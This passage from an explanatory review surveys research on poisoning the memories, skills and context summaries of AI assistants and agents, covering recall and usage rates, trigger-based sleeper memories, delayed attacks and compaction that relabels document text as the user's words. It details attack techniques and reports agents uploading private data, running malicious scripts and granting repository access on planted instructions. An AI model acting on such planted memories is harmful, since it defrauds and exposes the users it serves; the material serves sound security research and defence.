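The design of the test probably made the effect stronger. For preferences, the unrelated requests were based on real chatbot conversations on many subjects. For agent actions, the researchers paired each planted memory with a task written for a different one, so even the "unrelated" requests were work tasks. The competing notes came from PersistBench, an earlier benchmark of memories about users. If few of those notes concerned office procedures, the planted memory would have been one of the best matches for almost any task. It might rank lower for someone who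 uses an agent all day and has dozens of real work notes stored.

The selecting model did better with agent actions because it could reject notes that resembled the request but weren't useful for it, and because it didn't have to return a fixed number of notes. It still retrieved 13 to 19 percent of the planted notes for unrelated tasks (the upper figure is 18 in the paper's main results). It also chose from a smaller set of notes than the similarity search did, so the two methods are not strictly comparable.

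In these tests, assistants had saved the planted entries at the researchers' request. A further run on five models used entries that the attack itself had produced. The selecting model recalled 87.5 to 96.7 percent of the preferences for related requests and 4.5 to 7.2 percent for unrelated ones, so the origin of the entries made little difference.

### When the model receives the memory and nothing happens

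*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked planted memories through long series of tasks and recorded, for each session, whether the memory was recalled and whether it had an effect. The agents worked on office tasks, travel, banking and Slack messages. Each task was a new session, and all the sessions in a series shared one memory system. In most runs, a payload appeared once, in a tool result during the first session, and everything after that was ordinary work. The attacker had a goal that was easy to check, such as getting the agent to transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel.

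The researchers compared five open-source memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti builds a graph of people and things and their relations, and Mem0 extracts single facts. Letta combines searchable archives with a short core memory that is always in the agent's context. Memora stores facts with links to the sessions they came from.

When GPT-5.6 Luna received a planted memory with a fairly simple payload, it usually did not carry out the attack. It carried out the attack in about 23 percent of these sessions with four of the memory systems, and in 14 percent with Mem0. When the researchers tuned the payloads to each system, the figures rose to between 29 and 64 percent. In the most extreme case of recall without action, GLM-5.3-Flash with Letta received the planted memory in every later session and acted on it in 15 percent.

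In runs that mixed all four kinds of work, agents used planted memories much less when they were irrelevant to the session, but recall fell only modestly. Memora recalled the planted memory in 84 percent of later sessions that involved the same kind of work as the attack and in 71 percent of the others. Once the memory was in the context, the agent carried out the attack in 29 percent of the matching sessions and only 5 percent of the rest. A-MEM, Letta and Mem0 followed the same pattern. In these systems, planted memories stayed dormant mainly because the model didn't use them, whereas in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues, the model that selected memories kept most of the irrelevant ones out of the context.

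Once a planted memory is in the context, it needs only a suitable request, or a more compliant model, to take effect. But an unprompted bank transfer is an odd thing to do during a calendar task. A milder aim, such as slanting the agent's recommendations, might affect unrelated work more easily.

Yang and colleagues also found that a planted memory can come back without matching the request. In one Memora run, the search returned 12 harmless facts, and the system then added 7 earlier sessions linked to those facts. One of those sessions contained the payload, and it was added because the search had returned a harmless fact from the same session.

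### How wording affects recall, and what storage removes

A similarity search compares meanings, but two sentences that make the same claim can still get different scores for the same request. A memory is more likely to be retrieved if it is worded like the requests it is meant to influence. Attackers can exploit this without seeing the user's stored memories, since they only need to guess what people ask about a subject. Pulipaka and colleagues reworded their planted memories this way and used a model to check that each new version kept the original meaning. Their retrieval rates may therefore be higher than plainly worded memories would reach.

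The attacker doesn't fully control the phrasing, however, because assistants usually paraphrase what they store. The recall tests therefore used the sentences the assistants wrote when asked directly to save the false memories. Where an assistant refused, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did with agent actions, the researchers used another model's version. Those tests show what Claude would do with such a memory, but not how it would have phrased it.

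Paraphrase also removes most traces of where the claim came from. In the Brand X example, the payload may have been awkward or suspicious, but the stored entry contains neither its wording nor the name of the page. Both the model that later receives the entry and an investigator who finds it have only the sentence itself to judge by.

Memory systems differ in how much they rewrite what they store. A-MEM can keep much of a session's original text, whereas Mem0 reduces the session to facts. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, this reduction also filtered out some of the planted text. With the simpler payloads, some version of that text survived storage in 61 percent of the Mem0 runs, compared with 98 or 99 percent for the other four systems. The researchers counted fragments as well as full paraphrases, so the higher figures include entries that had lost part of their meaning.

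Even when a memory system keeps the original text, the assistant may not see it. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the payload word for word. But its search returns only relations between things, and those it returned didn't include the instruction, so the payload couldn't reach that session.

### Whether the memory is still there later

Pulipaka and colleagues tested planted memories in a new session, but didn't wait weeks before doing so. They had just put the memory in the store, so nothing had merged it with other notes, pushed it out or deleted it, and no user had corrected it. Their rates therefore measure recall of memories that have survived, but not how many survive. The researchers also point out that a model that silently ignores a planted memory leaves it in place, where it may better suit a later request.

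Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems over as many as 60 sessions, during which the systems kept storing new material. In four of them (A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora), the agent carried out the attack less often after 30 sessions than in the first ten, and recall mostly fell as well. Letta showed no decline. The attack succeeded in about 15 percent of sessions throughout, and recall stayed above 50 percent, probably because the planted text had entered the core memory that Letta shows the agent every time.

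The attack was also weaker when the memory system already held more memories. The researchers repeated the mixed-work runs after loading each system with about 50 harmless earlier conversations. The table gives percentages of all sessions after the payload, including runs in which the system had stored nothing from it. Mem0 stored nothing from the payload in about half its runs.

| Memory system | Recalled, store empty at start | Recalled, after about 50 conversations | Acted on, store empty at start | Acted on, after about 50 conversations |
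|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 | 38.0 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 55.7 | 7.9 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 | 19.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 74.4 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

The planted memory was stored about as often as before, so the drop came afterwards, when it competed with real ones. Letta went from the highest rate of successful attacks to none. The researchers suggest that the existing notes influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory, so that the planted text seldom got there. A new user with an almost empty store may be easier to attack than a long-standing one, at least with these systems.

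The low rates per session add up over a long series. With the fuller store, Memora's agent carried out the attack in 5.3 percent of later sessions, but it did so at least once in 45 percent of the runs.

A planted memory can outlast its original entry by producing others. When an agent acts on the memory, the system stores a record of that session, which may include the attacker's instruction as something the agent has done before. With the tuned payloads, 37 to 63 percent of recalls, depending on the system, included an entry that had acquired the planted text after the first session. The benchmark excluded recalled notes from the records it stored, so these entries did not come from copying old notes into new records. A product that summarizes whole conversations, including recalled notes, could produce more of them.

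*MemPoison* (2026) tested whether planted memories survive the routine upkeep of a memory store. The researchers planted memories with a chosen trigger, ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue, and applied three kinds of upkeep: merging, updating and forgetting notes. The attack's success rate stayed high under all three. However, the researchers had worded these memories to seem important and to avoid being overwritten, so the result is weak evidence of how well a plain false preference would survive.

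In that experiment, merging lowered a separate measure of accuracy from 0.93 to 0.81, as summaries blurred details or added unsupported ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found the same problem in memories that nobody had attacked. Each update rewrites the results of earlier updates, so small errors accumulate. In one comparison, an agent that rewrote its memory in place scored 43.2, against 76.6 for one that kept the raw records. Typical errors included lessons generalized too far. Errors like these could erase the planted Brand X preference, leaving only a remark about parties, or widen it from drinks to everything the brand sells.

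Some designs might drop a planted memory without anyone noticing an attack. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes one system that moves information into lasting memory only after it recurs, and a claim from a single web page might never recur. According to the survey, many systems also let memories fade without recording who authorized the decision or how to reverse it. If a planted memory disappeared this way, the user would not learn that it had been there.

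All these tests ran on research agents and measured survival in sessions or rounds of dialogue instead of days. None examined whether a planted memory survives weeks of ordinary use in a consumer assistant such as ChatGPT, while the product rewrites its profile of the user and the user corrects what looks wrong.

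## Memories made to wait for a chosen trigger, and other places to hide

When a planted memory depends on its topic, as the Brand X entry does, the attacker has little control over when it takes effect. The entry may come up in a conversation where it looks out of place, or the user may never ask about drinks. For more control, the attacker can tie the memory to a trigger, which is a word, topic or event chosen in advance to activate it. The attacker wants the assistant to recall the memory whenever the trigger appears and never otherwise.

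### Recall on cue, silence otherwise

The attack in *MemPoison* aims to make the memory system store the false claim together with its trigger, retrieve the entry for requests that contain the trigger, and not retrieve it for other requests.

Storing the trigger and the claim intact is difficult because many memory systems select and rewrite what they keep. The system may drop the trigger as noise, save the trigger and the claim as two separate entries, or rephrase the trigger so that it no longer matches. The researchers therefore worded the text so that the trigger and the claim depend on each other. They also searched automatically for a trigger that tends to survive rewriting and gives any text containing it a distinctive vector. An attacker can run this search with only their own embedding model, without access to the victim's.

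They tested the attack on A-MEM, Mem0 and LangMem (the memory component of the LangChain agent toolkit). Each system served a personal, a medical and a financial agent. Every memory store began with 2,000 ordinary entries, and the attacker added one entry through a single turn of conversation. The table gives percentages, and its "followed" column counts all requests with the trigger, including those where the system had not stored or retrieved the memory.

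| Memory system and agent | Stored | Top search result when triggered | Followed when triggered | Correct answers without the trigger | Correct answers with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM, personal | 100 | 93 | 89 | 87 | 91 |
| A-MEM, medical | 98 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 87 |
| A-MEM, financial | 100 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 87 |
| LangMem, personal | 91 | 90 | 83 | 94 | 94 |
| LangMem, medical | 100 | 79 | 77 | 84 | 86 |
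| LangMem, financial | 99 | 80 | 79 | 87 | 86 |
| Mem0, personal | 98 | 98 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Mem0, medical | 94 | 94 | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| Mem0, financial | 97 | 95 | 91 | 89 | 91 |

When the researchers planted the same false claim without a trigger, the systems usually stored it, but it was never the top search result and never changed an answer. So the trigger, not the claim's subject, caused the retrieval.

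The evidence that the memory stays inactive without its trigger is less direct. The researchers reported how often the agent correctly answered requests that lacked the trigger, and that share stayed within four percentage points of its level without an attack. The memory therefore seldom spoiled an ordinary answer. But they did not report how often these requests retrieved the memory, so the search may sometimes have returned it and the model ignored it.

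A chosen trigger also helps the assistant retrieve the planted memory when it has stored many others. In tests by Yang and colleagues, about 50 earlier conversations were enough to reduce recall of planted memories in all five systems. In *MemPoison*, the triggered memory remained the top result more than 95 percent of the time as the store grew from 1,000 to 7,000 ordinary entries.

The researchers describe two ways to deliver such a memory. A colleague could plant it by talking to a workplace assistant with a shared memory, or an outsider could hide it in a web page or email. Their tests used conversation, so their results are weaker evidence for memories planted through outside content.

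The researchers tried two defenses. One discarded entries with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. At the strictest setting, the attack still succeeded 40 percent of the time, and the agent answered only 71 percent of ordinary questions correctly. At the loosest setting, the attack succeeded 88 percent of the time, and the agent answered 86 percent of the questions correctly. The other defense paraphrased both new entries and later requests, but the attack was built to survive rewriting and succeeded 77 to 89 percent of the time. Neither defense checked where an entry came from.

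Results varied more in Hermes, where the model itself decides what to save. The attack succeeded 12 percent of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, 71 percent with GPT-5.4, 84 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at least 96 percent with four other models. Claude stored the memory in only 20 percent of attempts. But when a separate system saved the memories and Claude only answered from what it was given, the attack succeeded 88 percent of the time. Claude was much better at rejecting a bad memory than at ignoring one already stored, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the two setups differed in other ways.

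### What a trigger costs the attacker

A memory that takes effect only when triggered is harder for the user to discover by accident. Each time the Brand X entry distorts an unrelated answer, the user may wonder why, look through the stored notes and delete it. A trigger also lets the attacker hold the memory back until it is more useful, such as when the user is making a large payment.

The drawback for the attacker is that the memory may never take effect. In the earlier invented example, the Brand X memory had about a 60 percent chance of affecting at least one of 100 conversations. Suppose instead that a chosen trigger appears in 1 conversation in 1,000 and the memory then works 80 percent of the time. The chance that it affects at least one of 100 conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.8)^100, or about 8 percent.

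The attacker can improve these odds by supplying the trigger, for example in a second document that the user asks the assistant to read. But then the user has to open that document too, and the second document leaves more evidence. The attacker can also choose a phrase the user is likely to type, but a common phrase brings up the memory more often, which makes the attack less secret. *MemPoison* measured success on requests that already contained the trigger, so its rates don't account for how often the trigger would occur in normal use.

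A user who reads through the memory list can still see an entry that has a trigger. An unusual trigger phrase might even make the entry easier to spot.

Everyday remarks can also trigger a planted instruction. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, tested instructions meant to take effect when a request mentioned a deadline, stress or a place, or met two conditions at once. The earlier conversation was still in the model's context. With 50 cases of each type, the attacks succeeded 72 to 88 percent of the time on Qwen3.5-Plus and 64 to 82 percent on the smaller Qwen3.5-Flash. When the trigger was instead the agent's use of a particular tool, the rate was 12 percent for both models. The researchers did not measure how often the agent carried out the attack when the cue was missing, so the experiment does not show that the instruction stays inactive without it.

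### Passing an immediate test and failing a delayed one

That experiment was part of a larger benchmark. Li and colleagues use the name "Sleeper Attack" for any attack in which outside content persists after the current request ends and a later, harmless request triggers it. They compared three places where the content can persist: session context (the earlier part of the same conversation, which stays in the model's input), memory and skills.

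Only memory attacks that carry over into a new conversation are sleeper memory poisoning in the strict sense. The others also have a delay between cause and effect.

The benchmark has 474 basic cases, each in four versions, for a total of 1,896. There is one version for each of the three places, and a fourth in which the attacker tries to get the harmful action done immediately. The attacker's goals cover six types of harm: financial loss, compromised accounts or systems, physical harm, and leaks of personal, financial or other sensitive data. The table gives average success rates for seven models, in percent.

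| What the attacker plants | Immediate attack | Session context | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to carry out later | 8.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 |
| An instruction to get missing details from the user, then act | 0.5 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 |
| A false value in saved information | 14.1 | 68.9 | 40.7 | 58.8 |

Every delayed version succeeded more often on average than the matching immediate one. GPT-5.4 looked safe in the immediate tests, where no strategy succeeded more than 3.7 percent of the time. But in the delayed tests, planted instructions succeeded in 35.2 percent of its memory cases, and false values succeeded in 63.3 percent of its skill cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 6.2 percent of the instructions in the immediate tests and 92.6 percent when they reached it through a skill.

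A model can resist an immediate attack by noticing that a web page contains a request its user didn't make. A delayed attack splits that request into two steps. In the first step, the agent only has to save a note, which is minor and fairly normal. When the agent later takes the harmful action, it is no longer reading the page, and the instruction comes from its own notes.

When an attacker plants a false value, the model may have no reason to refuse, because the user does want the action. In one simulated shop, the user asked the agent to delete a discontinued product, but the attacker had replaced the product's number on file with another product's. Qwen3.5-Flash asked for confirmation in the immediate version of the attack, but deleted the wrong product in the delayed version.

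Missing details help explain the near-zero rate in the second row. When the agent reads the hostile text, it lacks some of the details it needs to do the harm, so it would have to stop and ask the user for them. Later, those questions can seem routine. In one case, a user asked for nearby coffee shops. The agent first asked for the identifier of a private code repository and a collaborator's name, then gave that person access to the repository and listed the coffee shops. The simulated user was designed to cooperate, and a real user might have questioned the request.

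The benchmark may exaggerate the gap between immediate and delayed attacks. The researchers refined the wording of the delayed attacks on a separate model, but adapted the immediate attack from an earlier benchmark and describe no similar refinement for it. In the memory tests, they told the agent to review all its notes at the start of each interaction, which removed most of the uncertainty about whether it would retrieve them. They also told it not to ask about missing details in ordinary conversation. Two people checked a sample of 100 success rules and agreed that 9 were incorrect.

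A smaller test on OpenCode, an existing agent framework, supports the main result. The agent had working file, database and web tools in an isolated workspace. Delayed attacks succeeded in 40.0 percent of 150 tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2.

A low score in the benchmark doesn't always mean that a model resisted the attack. Qwen3.5-Flash saved false values to skills in only 11.3 percent of cases, but every one it saved led to a successful attack. Smaller models in the Qwen3 family often had low rates for memory and skills, possibly because they were bad at using those tools. The largest Qwen3 model tested had the highest average rate for all three strategies.

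### What an unsuccessful attack leaves behind

Li and colleagues planted an instruction in an agent's memory. In 51.8 percent of runs, the agent wrote to its memory but didn't carry out the attack, and these runs counted as failed attacks. To test whether they were harmless, the researchers opened a new session and gave two of the models another triggering request, without planting anything new.

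With Qwen3.5-Plus, a second request raised the success rate for instructions saved to memory from 41.0 to 85.6 percent of the cases in which the agent had written something. For false values in memory, the rate rose from 60.7 to 94.3 percent. The second request made little difference for skills, where the rate for instructions rose only from 27.2 to 28.6 percent. A security test that stops after one failed attempt can therefore miss memories that would have worked on the next attempt.

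How well the content lasts also depends on where it is stored. After planting a false value, the researchers inserted harmless requests before the request that used it, again with Qwen3.5-Plus. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Place | Used in the next interaction | Used after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Session context | 62.7 | 40.7 |
| Memory | 49.3 | 42.7 |
| Skills | 68.5 | 63.1 |

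In this test, the planted value lasted worst in session context, probably because newer text made it less prominent. Session context also ends with the conversation, whereas memory and skills carry over. The value lasted best in skills, perhaps because the agent consults a skill as a guide each time it does that kind of task.

The best of three defenses reduced the average attack success rate on four models from 31.8 to 16.4 percent. It used a separate model to check incoming text and block suspicious changes to memory and skills before the agent saved them.

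### Summaries an agent writes for itself

Session context can also survive in a summary after its original wording is gone. Agents summarize their context when it fills up, a process called compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this automatically at a set limit. Codex sends the model the whole history with an instruction to summarize it, then replaces the history with the summary.

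*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces Codex's instruction for writing summaries, which is to include important "constraints, or user preferences". If the model has mistaken a sentence on a web page for the user's preference, a faithful summary will include it. The supposed preference then stays in the context after the page is gone. Often nobody reads the summary, unlike an entry in a memory list.

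*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each time, the software put the summary of the earlier conversation in a user message. Text from a document could therefore reappear in the position reserved for the user's own words.

To test whether the summary's position mattered, the researchers used Progent, a security tool that sets an agent's permissions based on the user's request. In their banking tests, an attacker had planted an account number in data that the agent read. The attacker's account appeared in 16 of 30 sets of permissions when the summary was in the user's position, and in none of 28 when the same text was presented as a tool's output. A small, older model wrote these summaries. With Claude Code's default instruction, adding harmless work to the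 session had almost no effect on whether the summary kept the account number.

Newer models usually marked planted instructions as suspicious in their summaries, but rarely marked planted data. In one test, the user had said which account to pay the rent to, and a notice from the attacker gave a different one as a plain fact. When one model wrote permissions based on a newer model's summary, they allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 percent of cases. The figure was 59 percent when another model wrote them, and zero when the permissions were based on the user's own words.

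Fei and colleagues prove that there is a limit to what any check can do if it sees only text and has no record of who wrote it:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here p_L is the chance that the check accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A is the chance that it accepts one from the attacker's record. P_L and P_A are the distributions of texts that the check might see in each case. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much these distributions differ, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If TV is 0.2, a check that accepts 95 percent of legitimate values must accept at least 75 percent of the attacker's, and a better summarizing model can't lower that minimum. If the attacker imitates legitimate records perfectly, TV is 0 and the check accepts both equally often.

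The software can also lose track of the source before the model writes anything. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compared how nine coding agents prepare a conversation for summarizing. Five combine it into plain text and identify speakers only by labels within that text, which a hostile document can imitate. In tests of these agents' summarizing components, a false approval appeared in the summary as the user's own statement 87 to 100 percent of the time. The other four agents, including Codex, record the speaker in a separate field, and the same attack never succeeded.

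This is consistent with the Codex results above. In Dabirsiaghi's tests, the planted text often survived in the Codex summary, but the summary correctly attributed it to a document. The rent test used a plain fact that the summary seldom marked as suspicious. Keeping speakers separate prevents a document's text from being mistaken for the user's words, but it can't show that the document's contents are false.

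A false approval in a summary can lead an agent to run an attacker's commands. In a live test, pi, one of the five exposed agents, did so in about half the runs, and never in matching runs without the planted text. In tests with a simpler agent, the rate was about 20 to 40 percent when Dabirsiaghi filled the context to the length at which real agents compact it.

Summaries can also contain false permissions when nobody has attacked the agent. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) found unsupported approvals in 0.1 percent of one small model's summaries and 1.3 percent of another's. Some of these approvals had been given but later withdrawn. When Chu replaced such sentences with neutral text, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, though a later set of 48 runs showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11. A false approval in a summary therefore doesn't prove that outside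 content planted it.

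## How a recalled memory changes answers and actions

A planted memory, once recalled, appears in the model's context as one of several sentences about the user, and developers want the model to act on such sentences. For example, if a memory records the user's favorite drink, the assistant should take it into account when writing a party shopping list, without a reminder. A model that applies the false Brand X entry is using memory as its developers intended, because nothing in the context marks the entry as false.

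Pulipaka and colleagues call this process contextual assimilation. In their tests, planted memories had the most effect when they resembled useful context, such as a preference, a constraint, a work procedure or background to the task. The model could further the attacker's aim while still doing what the user asked, for example by putting Brand X first on the shopping list the user wanted.

According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, agents do better on long tasks when they save and recall memories freely, but doing so also gives attackers more opportunities.

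### True memories in the wrong place

Models also misuse memories that nobody planted. The ordinary notes in the recall tests came from *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark by several of the same researchers. It measures two such failures in chat assistants. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another. For example, a note about a user's diet might turn up in advice on a job application. In memory-driven sycophancy, a memory leads the model to agree with the user when it shouldn't, or to hold back an objective answer. Pulipaka and colleagues cite this benchmark and other earlier work as evidence that assistants do both. The benchmark doesn't cover agents that use tools or plan in several steps.

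Preventing leakage, the use of a memory outside its subject, would not stop most planted memories, because they have most of their effect within their subject. For example, a model that never mentioned drinks in a conversation about trains could still put Brand X on the shopping list.

Sycophancy is more directly useful to an attacker, because the model already tends to agree with its user and the attacker only has to supply a false opinion for the user. Suppose a planted memory records that the user supports a flat income tax, and the user later asks how tax systems compare. A sycophantic model will tilt its answer toward a flat tax, the position the attacker chose.

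### How often models used a planted memory

Pulipaka and colleagues gave each of their six models 200 conversations and 200 agent tasks. Half the requests in each set were related to the planted memory. Each test ran in a new session without the poisoned document. The planted memory was always in the model's context, so failures of recall did not affect the results.

Each conversation had three to six user messages. The unrelated conversations opened with a real user's question from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the model Kimi-K2.5 wrote the follow-up questions. For the related conversations, Kimi-K2.5 was given the planted memory and wrote all the questions on topics close to the memory's subject. Another model rejected conversations that revealed the memory's content. A judge model then rated the memory's influence on the answers from 1 (none) to 4, and any rating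 above 1 meant the memory was counted as used.

The agent tasks ran in simulated workspaces modeled on OpenClaw. Each workspace contained the files for a job, a profile of the user, and a memory file with the planted entry among ordinary ones. The judge counted the memory as used if the agent took, or tried to take, the action the attacker wanted.

The table gives the usage rates in percent. Each figure is based on 100 sessions.

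| Model | Conversations, related | Conversations, unrelated | Agent tasks, related | Agent tasks, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 0 | 83 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 0 | 79 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 | 2 | 60 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 | 5 | 89 | 17 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78 | 5 | 82 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 85 | 6 | 80 | 11 |

The 95 percent confidence intervals for related requests extend 6.5 to 10 points either way, so many of the differences between models are uncertain. The difference between related and unrelated requests is clear, because it was at least 42 points in conversations and at least 54 points in agent tasks for every model.

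A model that resists planted preferences may still carry out planted actions. GPT-5.4 had the lowest usage rate in related conversations (42 percent) and the second highest in related agent tasks (83 percent). Only Claude and DeepSeek had lower rates in related agent tasks than in related conversations. The two tests used different scoring and software, however, so these rates don't mean that GPT-5.4 was exactly twice as vulnerable when acting as an agent.

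Claude used the planted memory in 69 percent of related conversations, even though its system prompt warned that stored memories might be malicious. A general warning is hard to apply to a memory that looks like an ordinary preference.

### Three ways a memory changed the conversation

In the first pattern the researchers describe, the model treats a false health condition, religious practice or financial problem as a fixed requirement and builds its answer around it. One planted memory falsely recorded that the user had type 2 diabetes. If that user asked for a week of dinner ideas, an assistant that took this memory into account would leave out dishes high in sugar, and the user might never learn why.

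In the second pattern, as in the Brand X example, the model recommends a brand without being asked for one. Other memories in the test favored a maker of kitchen mixers or a company's refrigerators. The attacker can also smear a competitor, for instance by planting a memory that the user considers a restaurant chain unsafe.

The third pattern is political framing. When a user asked about a subject related to the planted belief, the model sometimes adopted the belief's framing instead of staying neutral. This may be the hardest effect for users to notice, because someone who sees only one account of a policy has nothing to compare it with, whereas a brand name stands out in an answer.

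The table shows how often models used each type of memory, in percent. It covers related and unrelated conversations together, so the rates for related conversations alone would be roughly twice as high.

| What the false memory did | Average of six models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted a product or brand | 41.5 | 20 | 51 |
| Invented a personal fact | 40.0 | 23 | 54 |
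| Discredited an opposing view | 35.7 | 24 | 45 |
| Smeared a competitor | 33.8 | 21 | 49 |
| Gave the user a belief | 28.0 | 13 | 44 |

Invented personal facts were the hardest of these memories to plant with a memory tool, but models used them almost as often as product promotion. Claude used them in 51 percent of conversations, more than any other type, possibly because ignoring a medical condition could make an answer dangerous, while ignoring a preference only makes it less personal. The model can't check whether the condition is real, so following the memory looks safer.

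In most of these cases, the memory shaped the substance of the answer rather than getting only a passing mention. The researchers rated such cases 3 or 4 and counted them as strong influence. The memory strongly influenced GPT-5.4 in 16 percent of all conversations and DeepSeek in 38 percent. The figures were 21 and 45.5 percent when weaker influence was included.

### From a false note to an action

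Because an agent has tools, a planted memory can lead it to cause harm directly. For example, if a false memory gives an outside address for exported files, the agent can complete the export the user asked for, then upload a copy to the attacker.

Across all six models, agents used the planted memory in 546 of 1,200 tasks, or 45.5 percent. They used it in 78.8 percent of related tasks and 12.2 percent of unrelated ones. The unrelated rate was higher than in conversations, probably because many planted work rules could apply to almost any job. For example, a rule to send every finished document to a certain archive applies whenever the agent finishes a document.

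When agents did not use the memory, they usually ignored it without comment. Claude refused openly most often, in 49 of the 134 tasks in which it did not carry out the attacker's action. The other five models each refused openly in 1 to 12 tasks.

The most dangerous memories were harder to plant, but agents used them more often once planted. In the next table, "written" gives the pooled injection rates for all six models with a memory tool. These rates are useful only for comparing types. "Used" covers related and unrelated tasks together. The researchers report malicious code and system hijacking as one group, but their figures for each area of work allow the two to be separated.

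| What the memory would make an agent do | Written, % | Used, % |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage work | 24.4 | 41.7 |
| Hijack a system | 23.7 | 39.3 |
| Spread harmful content to others | 20.0 | 40.4 |
| Send out private data | 17.6 | 55.6 |
| Run malicious code | 17.3 | 73.3 |

Among the researchers' categories, theft of private data had the highest usage rate for every model, from 44.4 percent for Claude to 66.7 percent for Gemini. They suggest that agents have trouble telling this theft apart from ordinary work. Backing up a file and stealing it can involve the same upload command, with only the address differing. A false memory that the address is the user's usual archive removes the main reason for suspicion.

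The 73.3 percent for malicious code is less certain because it comes from only ten memories, five about server administration and five about software development. Agents acted on the server memories in 27 of 30 tasks. Running an unfamiliar setup script is normal in server administration, which may explain the high rate. At the other extreme, agents that managed social media accounts used planted memories in 5 of 54 tasks.

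Multiplying the two columns gives between 8 and 13 percent for every type of memory. This estimate is rough because it leaves out recall and mixes several test conditions, but it suggests that models' caution when saving memories offers less protection than the injection rates alone imply. Models reject more of the memories about data theft, but the ones they save are more likely to cause harm.

### From usage rates to end-to-end rates

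To find how often the whole attack succeeds, one has to include the attempts that failed before the memory reached the model's context. Let N be the number of attempts, and let the other three symbols count the attempts that reached each step. Then

end-to-end rate = N_used / N = (N_written / N) × (N_recalled / N_written) × (N_used / N_recalled)

The three fractions are the injection rate, the retrieval rate and the usage rate. The second and third are measured only on cases that passed the previous step, so the intermediate counts cancel when the rates are multiplied. The product is therefore the exact share of cases that pass all three steps, even if the steps aren't independent. If the rates came from separate tests on different memories, their product would be only an estimate.

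For planted preferences and related requests, GPT-5.4 had an injection rate of 94.0 percent, a retrieval rate of 95.7 percent and a usage rate of 45.6 percent:

0.940 × 0.957 × 0.456 = 0.410

The system wrote 94 of 100 memories, recalled 90 of those, and used 41 of the 90, so the attack succeeded in 41.0 percent of attempts. In most of the failures, the system recalled the memory but did not use it.

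Pulipaka and colleagues made this calculation for five models, leaving out DeepSeek. They used the entries the attack produced, and a separate model selected which notes to recall. The table covers only related requests. Its last column gives the result for a system that instead copies every note into the context. All figures are percentages.

| Model and type of memory | Written | Recalled | Used | End to end | End to end, all notes copied |
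|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, preferences | 94.0 | 95.7 | 45.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.5, preferences | 100.0 | 95.0 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferences | 72.0 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferences | 92.0 | 96.7 | 83.1 | 73.9 | 80.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6, preferences | 99.0 | 94.9 | 73.4 | 69.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.4, agent actions | 81.0 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
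| GPT-5.5, agent actions | 79.0 | 98.7 | 83.3 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent actions | 3.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, agent actions | 65.0 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6, agent actions | 83.0 | 97.6 | 81.5 | 66.0 | 65.0 |

The end-to-end rates ranged from 41.0 to 73.9 percent for preferences and from 3.0 to 66.0 percent for agent actions. Claude had the lowest rate for agent actions because it stored only 3 of the 100 memories, though it acted on all 3. The other four models had rates of 60.0 to 66.0 percent for agent actions.

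The paper's abstract gives a higher range, saying that planted memories caused the attacker's intended actions in 60 to 89 percent of evaluations. This is the range of usage rates for related agent tasks, and it counts only cases in which the memory had already been stored and recalled. The abstract states this condition, but readers can easily miss it. (The introduction calls the same range a retrieval rate, but the results table shows that it is the usage rate.) The difference is large for Claude, which had a usage rate of 60 percent in the main test, while only 3 percent of attempts succeeded from start to finish.

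The end-to-end calculation also uses injection rates that don't match the main results. GPT-5.4 failed to store 6 of the 200 agent actions in the main test, but 19 of the 100 counted here. The figures must come from different runs or different versions of the attack. With the main test's injection rate of 97.0 percent, the end-to-end rate for GPT-5.4 would be about 75 percent instead of 63 percent.

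An attacker who can try several payloads does slightly better. When the researchers counted a memory as planted if any of their payloads worked, the highest end-to-end rate rose from 73.9 to 74.0 percent for preferences and from 66.0 to 70.0 percent for agent actions. Claude's rate for agent actions rose from 3.0 to 8.0 percent.

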